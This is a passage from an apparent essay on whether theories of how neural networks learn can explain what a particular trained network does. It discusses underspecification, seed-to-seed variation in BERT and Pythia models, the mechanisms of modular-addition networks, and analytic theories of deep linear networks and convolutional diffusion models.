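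The theory would still not identify which function she has. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on the same target from 1,000 different starting points and got many different functions, all of which fitted the training data. Their calculation predicted how the complexities of these functions were distributed, but it would not show which of several equally complex functions a given run had produced.

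Batterman and Woodward want to explain how networks in general can learn from images, which they say is very different from explaining why one particular network makes certain classification decisions. They add that the features networks use may be too complicated to translate into terms that people recognise. If they are right, a person could understand why networks like the cat classifier generalise and still be unable to say why this one called a terrier a cat.

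## Experiments that compare models trained the same way

Mingard and colleagues got many functions from a single target, which suggests a general argument against the strong claim. If a learning method can produce two models that label the same photograph differently, someone who knows only a theory of the method can't tell which one she has.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with a model of an epidemic that has only two adjustable numbers. While almost everyone is still susceptible, each infected person infects β others a day, and people stay infectious for D days on average. The number of cases then grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day. This rate is 0.3 both when β is 0.5 and D is 5 and when β is 1.3 and D is 1. A researcher who fits the model to the first weeks of an epidemic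 could end up with either pair, depending on the value of D at which gradient descent starts. At the peak, 23% of the population has the disease with the first pair, but only about 3% with the second. Even if she knows the epidemic's equations perfectly and understands gradient descent, she has to look at the fitted numbers to find out which forecast she has.

D'Amour and colleagues call a learning method underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on new data from the training source. A method that could produce both the shape classifier and the background classifier would be an example.

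The argument applies only to ways in which the models differ. A theory may still establish something about every model the method returns, just as every pair of values that fits the epidemic satisfies β − 1/D = 0.3. It may also predict how often each kind of model will occur, as Mingard and colleagues did for complexity. The argument's strength therefore depends on how much models trained the same way differ.

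### One hundred versions of BERT

The best-known experiment on this question used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT (trained it further) 100 times on pairs of sentences, to predict whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Every run began with the same BERT weights and used the same pairs. The runs differed only in the order of the pairs and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

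The 100 models performed similarly on new pairs from the same source. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer to an average of 93.1% of the questions. Of the 9,815 questions, 6,526 were answered correctly by every model and 526 were answered incorrectly by every model.

McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to detect models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This shortcut fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On questions of this type, the best model scored 66% and the worst 0%, with an average of 19%. Guessing would have scored 50%, because the models only had to say whether the first sentence implied the second. When the first sentence contained a phrase such as "behind the manager", the scores ranged from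 4% to 76%.

Some variation between runs is an accident of testing, since two equally good models can fail on different questions and a small test may happen to include more of one model's failures. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) estimates how much of the variation is real, using 1,000 fine-tunings each of a smaller and a larger BERT on another task. For the smaller BERT, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points, but only an estimated 0.21 points reflected real differences between the models. For the larger BERT, it was 2.24 points, of which an estimated 2.08 were real. A range of 66 points is far too wide to be an accident of testing.

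The 100 models also appear to fall into two groups. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the models that made some use of grammar lie in one region of low loss and those that mostly compared words lie in another. Moving the weights steadily from a model in one group to a model in the other would raise the loss along the way. Training can evidently settle in either region, and which one can't be determined from a score of 84% on the standard test.

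A theory of the method could have predicted part of this result. Someone who knew that word overlap is a good guide to the answers in the training data, and that training reinforces whatever lowers the error, might have predicted that the models would rely on overlap, as all 100 did to some extent. None scored above 4% on passive sentences, where a model has to recognize that "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers". That person could therefore have been confident that any one of the models would fail on passives, but could only have said that it would probably do badly when the doctor and the lawyer changed places.

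### Photographs, eyes and skin

D'Amour and colleagues call problems like the asthma rule structural failures, because the training data favour the misleading pattern. In an underspecified case, the data do not favour the bad solution over the good one, so knowing the data well doesn't help to work out which solution a model has learned.

To see how common such cases are, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. Their average accuracy on ordinary photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

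Classifiers with equal scores also disagreed about individual photographs. On average, two of them gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary photographs. They disagreed on 51% of the photographs in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, compared with 24.5% of ordinary photographs of the same types of object. A second set of classifiers, which were larger and trained on far more data, disagreed on 6% of ordinary photographs and 25% of those in ObjectNet.

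The medical results point the same way but are less certain. Ten versions of a system for detecting eye disease varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for images from the four familiar types of camera, but not for those from the new one. Ten versions of a system for diagnosing skin conditions varied in how well they did on different skin types. However, when D'Amour and colleagues checked four skin types, the variation was statistically significant for only one of them, with a p-value of 0.03. By chance alone, at least one of four independent checks would give a p-value that low about 11% of the time. The researchers describe these results as exploratory.

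They also trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models were about equally accurate, but they relied on gender to different degrees. For example, a model might rate "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

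The paper also contains a good example of what a theory of the method can do. D'Amour and colleagues calculated the error on new data for very large networks with one middle layer, in which the first set of weights is random and fixed and training adjusts only the second. Two such networks with different random weights have the same error, yet the functions they compute are nearly as different as two functions that accurate can be. For each network, there is a small shift of the inputs that roughly triples its error but hardly affects the other's.

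We can know from the theory alone that every such network has a weakness and how much damage that weakness can do, which would be useful to anyone planning to rely on one. But the direction of the harmful shift depends on the network's random weights, so they would have to examine the weights to find it.

### Does the complexity of training make opacity permanent?

Small differences between runs can have large effects, and Stein and Raidl compare the reasons to those found in weather systems and animal populations. They illustrate sensitivity to starting conditions with the equation x(n+1) = 4x(n)(1 − x(n)), a simple model of how a population changes from one generation to the next. After ten steps, x is about 0.53 if it starts at 0.51 and about 0.996 if it starts at 0.52.

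Measuring the starting state is an obstacle with a double pendulum, but a computer can record every starting weight of a network. Stein and Raidl therefore argue that sensitivity limits what they call pragmatic understanding, the ability to foresee the main effects of a choice without doing the full calculation. In one study they cite, changing the rule for drawing the random starting weights changed the test error by up to 12 percentage points. In another, the choice of rule determined whether training worked at all. Because these studies compared different rules, they show that engineers find it hard to foresee the effects of their own decisions. The BERT experiment is better evidence that models can differ even when all those decisions are the same.

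Feedback creates another difficulty, because the step that gradient descent takes for one weight depends on all the other weights. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why researchers struggle to find a manageable formula for how the weights of a realistic network develop. Without one, researchers have to experiment and generalise from the results. This brings the usual risks, such as experiments that favour the result they want and statistical tests whose assumptions don't hold.

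The last difficulty is that trained networks are sensitive to their training data. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which altering one training image, too slightly for a person to see, changed a classifier's answers on 16 of 30 test images. Reordering the same training examples, such as by putting easy ones first, can also change how fast a network learns and how it generalises. If each network depends heavily on its data, explanations that apply to many networks may be harder to find, but Stein and Raidl leave this open because they know of no studies that have tested it.

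From these three features they conclude that some opacity may be irreducible. The "may" is needed because a process can have these features and still be well understood. The model with two weights in the previous section has feedback, because each weight's step depends on the error that both weights produce together, and its result depends on its starting weights. Yet a little algebra gives the result for any starting weights and any single data point. The population equation is far more sensitive to its starting value, but mathematicians have an exact formula for its nth value. They also know that, for almost any starting value, about 20% of the values in a long run will be below 0.1.

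So the claim does not follow from the three features alone, though it could still be true of large networks. There may never be a quicker way to find their exact final weights than training them. But people rarely need the exact weights, and Stein and Raidl themselves suggest looking for coarser descriptions. Ecologists can predict the rise and fall of predator and prey populations without following each animal, and a theory of training might predict how fast a network learns without following each weight.

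Even permanent ignorance about training would not make trained models permanently opaque, because researchers can also study a finished model directly.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, did this with networks that had learned addition on a clock with 59 hours. Sums wrap around as they do on an ordinary clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Both of their main networks placed the numbers around circles, a pattern the next section explains, but used the circles differently.

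One network used what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock procedure. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° from the top and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1. To add angles this way, the network has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other.

The other network used what they call the Pizza procedure. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which is usually inside the circle. For 10 and 3, this point is on the line that runs through the centre of the clock from midway between 12 and 1 to midway between 6 and 7. So are the halfway points for 11 and 2, 12 and 1, and every other pair that adds up to 1 on the clock. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the halfway point is on. This requires absolute values but doesn't require multiplying one input by the other.

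The Pizza procedure works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 hours no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the output scores of a network that uses this procedure should favour its answer less strongly when the numbers are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in one network and not in the other. Once they isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the first network's output scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

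They also restricted each network to one of its circles. The Pizza network then failed completely for certain differences between the two numbers, and got only 32.8% of all sums right. With three circles, which have different spacings and so fail on different sums, it got 91.4% right. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference between the numbers, and with three circles it got every sum right. Someone who knew which procedure a network used could therefore predict what kind of damage would make it fail, and on which sums.

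This supports the argument from differing models less than it may seem to, because the two networks had different architectures. The Clock network had ordinary attention, the mechanism that lets a language model combine information from different positions in its input, while the Pizza network had constant attention. Ordinary attention makes it easy to multiply inputs, which the Clock procedure requires, and the rest of the network makes it easy to compute absolute values. Knowing the architecture therefore helps explain which procedure each network learned here. But Zhong and colleagues also report that small changes to the settings or the starting weights can lead to different procedures, and that some networks run several imperfect versions side by side.

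McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, question whether the procedures are really different. They compare the procedures to two programs that search a network of roads in the same order but store their lists of places differently. On their account, all these networks approximate a method from number theory. Suppose we want a number between 0 and 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 satisfies both. Similarly, each group of neurons in a network narrows down the possible answers, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups favour.

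McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion, that the outputs of networks trained on this task tend to have the same geometry, although their first layers can take different forms. It covers only modular addition and doesn't test its suggestion that the approach could extend to more complex tasks.

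Whether two networks work the same way can therefore depend on how closely we compare them. A theory that predicted the shared strategy would explain much about any one of these networks, which counts in favour of the strong claim. But it wouldn't be enough to predict which sums would fail if someone removed all but one of the circles. McCracken and colleagues also did not derive the strategy from the learning method alone. Their proofs assume that each neuron's response to the numbers follows a regular wave, which they checked by examining trained networks.

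### Language models trained from different seeds

Training a large language model many times is expensive, so the best evidence about language models comes from small ones. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 training runs of the Pythia models, ten for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Unlike the 100 versions of BERT, these models were trained from scratch, each starting with entirely different random weights. The order of the training text also differed between runs.

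The runs were very much alike in most respects. Models of the same size had similar accuracy and improved at about the same stages of training. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both were at the largest size, and in both the loss had suddenly jumped during training. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) independently compared the models' predictions and found that these two were far from the others of their size.

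The models agreed less about individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa reached about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. For questions with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Some of this disagreement probably comes from guessing, since these small models did no better than chance on several of the harder tests. The runs also varied considerably on tests of gender bias, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect the tests were unreliable, which is a reason for some caution about the earlier results on BERT and gender too.

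Theory gives a reason to expect language models to converge. Only one set of next-token probabilities, the correct one, is best under their training objective. Two models that learned the source of the text perfectly would therefore make identical predictions, whatever their starting weights. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tested how close real models come to this by measuring how much predictions diverged between five runs of each Pythia size at each stage of training.

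At first, all the models gave nearly equal probabilities to every token. Between about step 16 and step 256 they became much more alike, as they learned how common each token is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, which is when they began to use the context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest models ended up about as far apart as they had been before training. Throughout training, the models' predictions of the text kept improving, even while the models were becoming less alike.

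Convergence also depended on the word. The models came to agree about common words and about function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less about nouns, verbs and adjectives, and for rare words their predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start. This is roughly as expected, because the training text contains many examples of common words and few of rare ones. The theoretical argument for convergence is therefore more useful for inputs that the training data cover well than for unusual inputs, where people are more likely to wonder what their model will do.

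More recent evidence on grammar fits this pattern. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares how well models trained with three different seeds tell grammatical phrases from ungrammatical ones, across 34 phenomena and 96 configurations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst seed averaged 0.061 and was at most 0.160 in nine cases out of ten. For models well above chance, a gap of 0.160 corresponds to about eight percentage points of accuracy, much less than the 66 points that separated the versions of BERT. However, the BERT versions were tested on sentences chosen to expose a shortcut, so the smaller gap does not show that newer models would agree on such sentences.

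### From one model to another

If models trained in the same way have much in common, a researcher could examine one closely and apply what she learns to the rest. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify this. Part of the difficulty is that a component might do the same job in two models but sit in a different place, appear at a different stage of training or work with different components.

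Trott tested this with attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a language model draws on as it processes the current one. Some heads attend mainly to the previous token, and Trott looked for these in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, at 16 points during training. They appeared after roughly 1,000 steps, at about the same time in different seeds and somewhat earlier in larger models. Their positions varied more, which is not surprising because the heads within a layer are interchangeable, like the 100 middle neurons of the cat classifier.

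*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mixture in four seeds of another small model. Maps of the models' internal structure had the same overall shape in all four. One feature of the maps developed similarly in two seeds and differently in the other two, and the researchers did not investigate why.

Huh and colleagues proposed a much bolder idea in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow and learn from more data, even if one learns from text and another from images. Trott notes that if this is right, larger models might also converge on similar mechanisms. The results of Fehlauer and colleagues offer the hypothesis some indirect support, since their larger models became more alike late in training. But they measured only the models' predictions, and models can make the same predictions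 through different mechanisms.

Models with similar representations may still use them differently. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to extract information, such as a word's part of speech or a text's topic, from the Pythia models' internal representations. The results were similar across seeds, which shows that the information is present in all the models, but not that they all use it in the same way. The 100 versions of BERT started with identical representations, yet some learned to tell who visited whom much better than others.

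How safely a finding carries over to other models also depends on how many models researchers have examined. If all nine seeds of a model have a certain kind of head, as many as 28% of all seeds could still lack it, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If 100 out of 100 models share a feature, as the versions of BERT shared their failure on passives, the figure falls to 3%. A researcher who trains one more version of BERT in the same way can be fairly sure, before testing it, that it will fail on passives. Her confidence would come mostly from tests of the other models, and she would still have to test her own to learn whether it can tell that the doctor visited the lawyer.

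## Cases where theory predicts what a particular network learns

In a few cases, someone who knows the learning method and the training data can predict much about a trained network without looking inside it. These cases are the best evidence for the strong claim. Some of the predictions were made before anyone had inspected a network, and others afterwards. Most depend on assumptions that ordinary networks don't satisfy.

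### One pattern at a time

According to *Neural networks* (2023), a "gold standard" of understanding would be an exact solution for how training and generalisation error change over time in a network of any depth, trained on any data. That is out of reach for ordinary networks. However, *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives exact solutions for deep linear networks, in which each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs without applying a threshold-like function.

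Extra layers change how a linear network learns, but they do not let it compute anything new, because multiplying the weights of two layers together gives a single layer that does the same job. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), the same researchers use the example of a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In a version of their example, all four things grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each thing has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

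A standard method, the singular value decomposition, breaks this table of facts into patterns. The first pattern is what all four things have in common. The second is the difference between animals and plants, and the last two separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. Each pattern has a strength, which is greater when the pattern accounts for more of the table. Here the strengths are about 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1.

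Consider one pattern of strength s. Its signal passes through two weights in a row, v and w, so the network represents the pattern with strength a = vw, and the error is (s − a)². If w is close to zero, changing v makes little difference to the error, so gradient descent hardly changes v. The same is true the other way round. Two small weights therefore grow slowly at first, then faster as each increases the effect of the other, until a is close to s and little error remains. If v and w start out equal,

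τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a unit of time that gets longer as the learning rate gets smaller. The same equation describes a population that multiplies until it runs short of food. Its solution shows that a pattern that starts at strength a₀ reaches half its full strength at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

If a₀ is 0.001, a pattern of strength 4 takes about 1.04τ to reach half strength, and a pattern of strength 1 takes about 3.45τ. The network therefore learns the strongest pattern first, and each pattern appears fairly suddenly after a long wait. With only one layer of weights, patterns of any strength would reach half strength after about 0.69τ if they started from zero. So the theory also predicts how learning would have gone if the network had been built differently.

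In the example, the network half-learns the difference between animals and plants at about 2.15τ and the difference between the canary and the salmon at 3.45τ. In between, it treats the canary as an animal that might be either a canary or a salmon. The formula predicts that the network's score for "the canary can swim" rises from almost 0 to about 0.38 and then falls back towards 0. We can therefore predict a specific wrong answer at a particular stage of this network's training without examining any weights.

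Saxe and colleagues also show that a linear network learns only as many patterns as it has middle neurons, starting with the strongest. With two middle neurons, this network would never learn to tell the canary from the salmon and would end up giving each a score of 0.5 for swimming.

The formulas assume that the inputs are uncorrelated, that the learning rate is very small and that the starting weights give each pattern its own route through the middle layer. To test them without the last assumption, Saxe and colleagues trained networks from small random weights on 32 items with 1,000 features each. The patterns then competed for the same neurons, which delayed learning somewhat, but the formula was still a reasonable approximation. It also worked fairly well for a network with a smooth threshold-like function, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task. Such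 a network is nearly linear while its weights are small, and they do not expect the formulas to remain accurate once it is no longer nearly linear.

This case comes closest to supporting the strong claim, but a deep linear network is not very opaque. Its layers multiply out to one table of weights, and the table for the canary and the others lists their properties. The hard part was understanding how training produced the table. The theory also doesn't predict how each middle neuron responds, because that depends on the random starting weights. Two runs could give the same answers throughout training even if no middle neuron in one matched any in the other.

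### Addition with waves

Networks that learn modular addition are a harder test, because nobody knew how they worked until researchers reverse-engineered one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon added all of those pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

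Nanda and colleagues found that the network represented each number by its position on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, each step from one number to the next is k/113 of a full turn, so the number a has the coordinates cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113). These coordinates rise and fall in regular waves as a increases, and they are called Fourier features. The network combined the coordinates of a and b to find the position of their sum. It then gave each possible answer c a score proportional to

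cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The angle for the right answer is a whole number of turns, so its cosine is 1. Every other answer has a lower cosine, but the difference can be small. With k = 1, the number next to the right answer gets 0.998, so a slight inaccuracy could produce a mistake. The network avoided this by adding the scores for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the number next to it gets about −2.

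Several tests supported this account. The waves explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 middle neurons with simple formulas based on the waves, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while removing everything except those five made it slightly better.

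Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to look for, they could also explain the sudden improvement. The waves formed between about the 1,400th and 9,400th passes, while the network still did badly on new sums. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers that were getting in the way. But the researchers had no theory that could predict when the improvement would come.

Their work started from the trained network and did not explain why training produces waves. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) derived an explanation from the learning method. A network's margin on a sum is its score for the right answer minus its highest score for a wrong one, and its overall margin is the smallest margin on any sum. Doubling all the weights widens every margin, so a fair comparison between networks has to hold the overall size of the weights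 fixed.

The derivation relies on an earlier theorem. If training minimises the loss plus a very small penalty on the size of the weights, the resulting network has nearly the largest margin possible for weights of that size. Like the preference for a small norm in the two-weight example, this preference for a large margin selects some of the many networks that fit the data. Anyone who can work out which weights have the largest margin knows where training should end up, provided it finds the minimum.

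Morwani and colleagues worked this out for a network with one middle layer whose neurons square the sum of their inputs. Squaring is useful for adding angles because

(cos x + cos y)² = cos²x + cos²y + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y)

The third term is a wave that depends only on the sum, and other neurons can cancel the remaining terms. Morwani and colleagues begin their proof by giving every pair of numbers equal importance and finding which single neuron would add most to the average margin for its size. Its weights form a wave of a single frequency. They then show how to combine such neurons so that the margin is the same on every sum, which proves that no other network with weights of that size can do better.

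The theorem applies to a clock with p hours, where p is a prime number, and a network with at least 4(p − 1) middle neurons. If such a network has the largest possible margin, each neuron has one frequency, and every possible frequency appears in some neuron. Morwani and colleagues trained such a network on a clock with 71 hours. Its margin approached the predicted maximum, and its weights formed the predicted waves. They also constructed weights that give the right answer to every sum without relying on a few frequencies, but these have a smaller margin.

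Here the theory came after researchers had inspected trained networks. Morwani and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation of what Nanda and colleagues and others had found, and McCracken and colleagues describe the same order of events. The order matters because people who already know the answer can look for assumptions that lead to it. The squaring neurons and the unusual way of measuring the size of the weights both make the proof easier, and it is hard to say whether anyone would have thought of waves without first seeing them in a trained network.

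The theorem is still useful for new networks. Someone who trains a network of this kind with 400 middle neurons on a clock with 101 hours can predict, before looking inside, that each neuron will carry one wave and that all 50 frequencies will be present, but not which neuron will have which frequency. No generalisation bound provides such a prediction about the mechanism inside a particular network.

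The prediction does not hold for Nanda's transformer, the network that began this line of research. It used five of the 56 frequencies available on a clock with 113 hours. According to McCracken and colleagues, transformers with one layer typically use between three and eight frequencies, while ordinary networks with one middle layer use all of them, or about half as many as there are numbers. The proof covers the second kind of network and assumes that it trains on every pair of numbers, which leaves no new sums to generalise to.

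More recent theory goes further but is still incomplete. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the analysis to sums of several numbers, but says it is still difficult to explain in theory how transformers do modular addition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses how the waves emerge from random starting weights in networks with two layers of weights. It attributes them to a "lottery ticket mechanism", a term that usually means that the random starting weights determine which parts of a network end up performing the computation. If that is the meaning here, a theory might explain why some parts take on this role without predicting which ones. Even if a network is known to use waves, it could follow either the Clock or the Pizza procedure.

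### Pictures made from patches

Theory has predicted individual outputs of image generators. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) studies networks trained on images with added random noise. The network learns how each pixel should change to remove the noise. To produce a new image, it starts from pure noise and makes many small corrections.

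The training objective and the data are not enough to predict what images a diffusion model will produce. A network that achieved the objective perfectly could only copy its training images. At each step, it would compute how likely each training image was to be the one that noise had been added to, and move the noisy image towards the likelier ones. Moving closer to one training image would make that one likelier still, so the process would end with a copy of it. Actual diffusion models produce images far from any in their training data, so they must deviate from the perfect solution in some systematic way.

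Kamb and Ganguli propose that two features of convolutional networks are responsible. The correction to a pixel depends only on the pixels near it, and the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears. They derive the best correction that any network could make under these two restrictions. Such a network would compare the patch around each pixel with every patch of that size in the training images, and move the pixel's value towards the values at the centres of the best-matching patches. Distant pixels can match patches from different images, so the finished picture is a mosaic of training patches that agree with their neighbours.

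Their simplest example has two training images, one completely black and one completely white. A perfect network could produce only those two. If each patch is three pixels by three, the restricted version can produce any picture in which every pixel has the same colour as most of its patch. It can produce black and white stripes two pixels wide, where each pixel shares its colour with six of the nine pixels in its patch, counting itself, but not stripes one pixel wide, where that number falls to three.

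The theory does not give the size of the patches, so Kamb and Ganguli measured it in trained networks. They found that it shrinks as the picture takes shape, to less than about five pixels near the end. Using these sizes, they gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. The table shows the median r² (1 would be a perfect match) for two types of convolutional network.

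| Training images | ResNet | UNet |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.90, with a different formula |

The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures for some of these, such as 0.95 for CIFAR-10, but the match is close either way. The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on images of clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs, and the formula often did the same when started from the same noise. Kamb and Ganguli explain that the patches in the late stages are so small that whether one part of the picture becomes a leg can't depend on how many legs there are elsewhere.

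Matching the UNet's pictures of faces required a different formula, in which each pixel can match only patches from its own position in the training images. A UNet can use the whole picture at once, which lets it determine each pixel's position. The ResNet can't, because at each step its output for each pixel depends on at most 17 by 17 pixels of a 32 by 32 picture. But the UNet followed the original formula on the other three sets of images, although it could have used position there too. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that position matters more for faces, since eyes and mouths appear in similar places. That is plausible, but they chose the formula by comparing both formulas with the network's pictures, so they did not predict from the theory which one would apply.

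The match is also worse for networks with attention, which connects distant parts of a picture and so breaks the first restriction. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² over 100 pictures was about 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that only copies training images. Some of the network's pictures closely resembled the predicted mosaic and others hardly resembled it, but most often the network seemed to have turned the mosaic into a more recognisable object. Many diffusion models use attention, and Kamb and Ganguli leave a full theory of its role to future work.

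For convolutional networks without attention, this is strong evidence that we can learn about an individual model from theory. With the formula, we can predict the picture a network will produce from new noise without running the network. We can also identify the training patches each part of the picture came from, and work out what the formula would produce if some training images were missing.

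The argument from differing models is weak here because the formula gives the same picture for every training run, so networks that match it closely cannot differ much from one another. Simon and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which diffusion models with different architectures produced nearly identical images from the same noise. If a learning method always leads to almost the same function, we can use a theory of the method to predict which function a trained network has learned.

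The theory may still not tell us how the network computes that function. The 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 contain about 51 million patches, one centred on each pixel. The formula compares the picture with all of them, whereas a trained network has only its weights and no list of patches to search, so it must reach nearly the same result in some other way. In Marr's terms, Kamb and Ganguli explain very well what the network computes and why, but not the procedure it uses. The prediction also depends on the entire training set, as Lillicrap and Kording would expect, so nobody could work out a picture by hand even though the principle is short.

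### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues, including Kamb, regard results like these as the beginnings of a general theory they call learning mechanics. They group the evidence for it into five categories, the first of which is solvable cases such as the deep linear network.

Second, networks often become simpler to describe as they become infinitely wide. A very wide network behaves in one of two ways, depending on how its output is scaled. In the "lazy" regime, each weight barely moves during training, but the tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. The network acts like a linear model with fixed features, and if it is trained with squared error, a formula gives the function it will learn, based on its architecture and data. These networks do not develop new features, however, and theories based on them often overestimate how much data real networks need. In the "rich"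 regime, the neurons adapt to the task. Simon and colleagues show both regimes in a network with only 200 hidden neurons. When they multiplied its output by 0.1, its weights lined up with the features of the function it was learning, but when they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, even though the loss fell.

Their third kind of evidence is simple laws about quantities that summarise a whole network. The best known relate a model's loss to its size, and the next section discusses them. Another concerns the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss depends on one weight as hw²/2, where h is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and leaves w further from it than before. With a learning rate of 0.01, this happens when the curvature exceeds 200.

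When each step uses all the training data, the curvature in the steepest direction typically rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value without training breaking down. Someone who knows only the learning rate can therefore usually predict this curvature for a particular network. Theorists have explained that the curvature stays near 2/η because overshooting pushes the weights towards places where the loss is less curved, but it is less clear why it rises in the first place.

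The fourth kind of evidence is about the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate. Theory shows how to scale these settings so that the best learning rate for a small network is also close to the best for a much wider one, so engineers don't have to search for it on the large network. The fifth is that different networks resemble one another in many ways, including their internal representations, though Simon and colleagues acknowledge that how similar the networks appear depends on how researchers measure similarity.

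Most of these results concern averages and totals, which fits Simon and colleagues' view that a theory should not aim to describe everything. The curvature would probably settle near the same value whether the cat classifier used the animal's shape or the sofa behind it, so this value would not help the researcher find out which.

Simon and colleagues leave questions like the one about the sofa mostly to interpretability. They write that learning mechanics will be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own". In a footnote, they invite the reader to write a function that tells dogs from cats using pixel values, and they say people invented deep learning because doing so is difficult.

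They want theory to explain how mechanisms form and to examine assumptions that interpretability researchers often take for granted, such as that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its neurons' activity. In return, interpretability gives theorists something definite to explain, as Nanda's work on modular addition did for Morwani. This division of labour is sensible, but it falls short of the strong claim because interpretability researchers still have to find the mechanisms.

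Simon and colleagues also respond to several objections, the most obvious being that researchers have worked on a theory for decades without finding one. They reply that successful deep learning is fairly recent, that many more people now work on the problem, and that other major sciences also took decades to develop. These are reasons to keep looking, but they are not evidence that a theory exists. Support for that claim comes mainly from the results above.

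A more serious objection is that theorists understand only very simple networks. Simon and colleagues agree that it will take a long time to build up to large language models. They hope that theories of small parts of the process will be useful in the meantime, and point out that some already help engineers train large models. But an engineer who uses theory to choose a learning rate may still not know any more about why the finished model gives a particular answer.

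Others object that the high-level behaviour of a model is what matters, and that a theory of training is too detailed to capture it. Simon and colleagues answer that deep learning needs a psychology as well as a physics and a biology. The psychology would study a model's capabilities, personality and goals, and they place it furthest from their own work. On their view, then, a complete learning mechanics could still leave many of the questions people ask about a model to other fields.

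Some people say we need a theory of data instead of a theory of learning. Proponents of a theory of learning reply that we need both. The work on diffusion models supports this reply, because Kamb and Ganguli needed both the architecture and the training images to predict the pictures the models generate.

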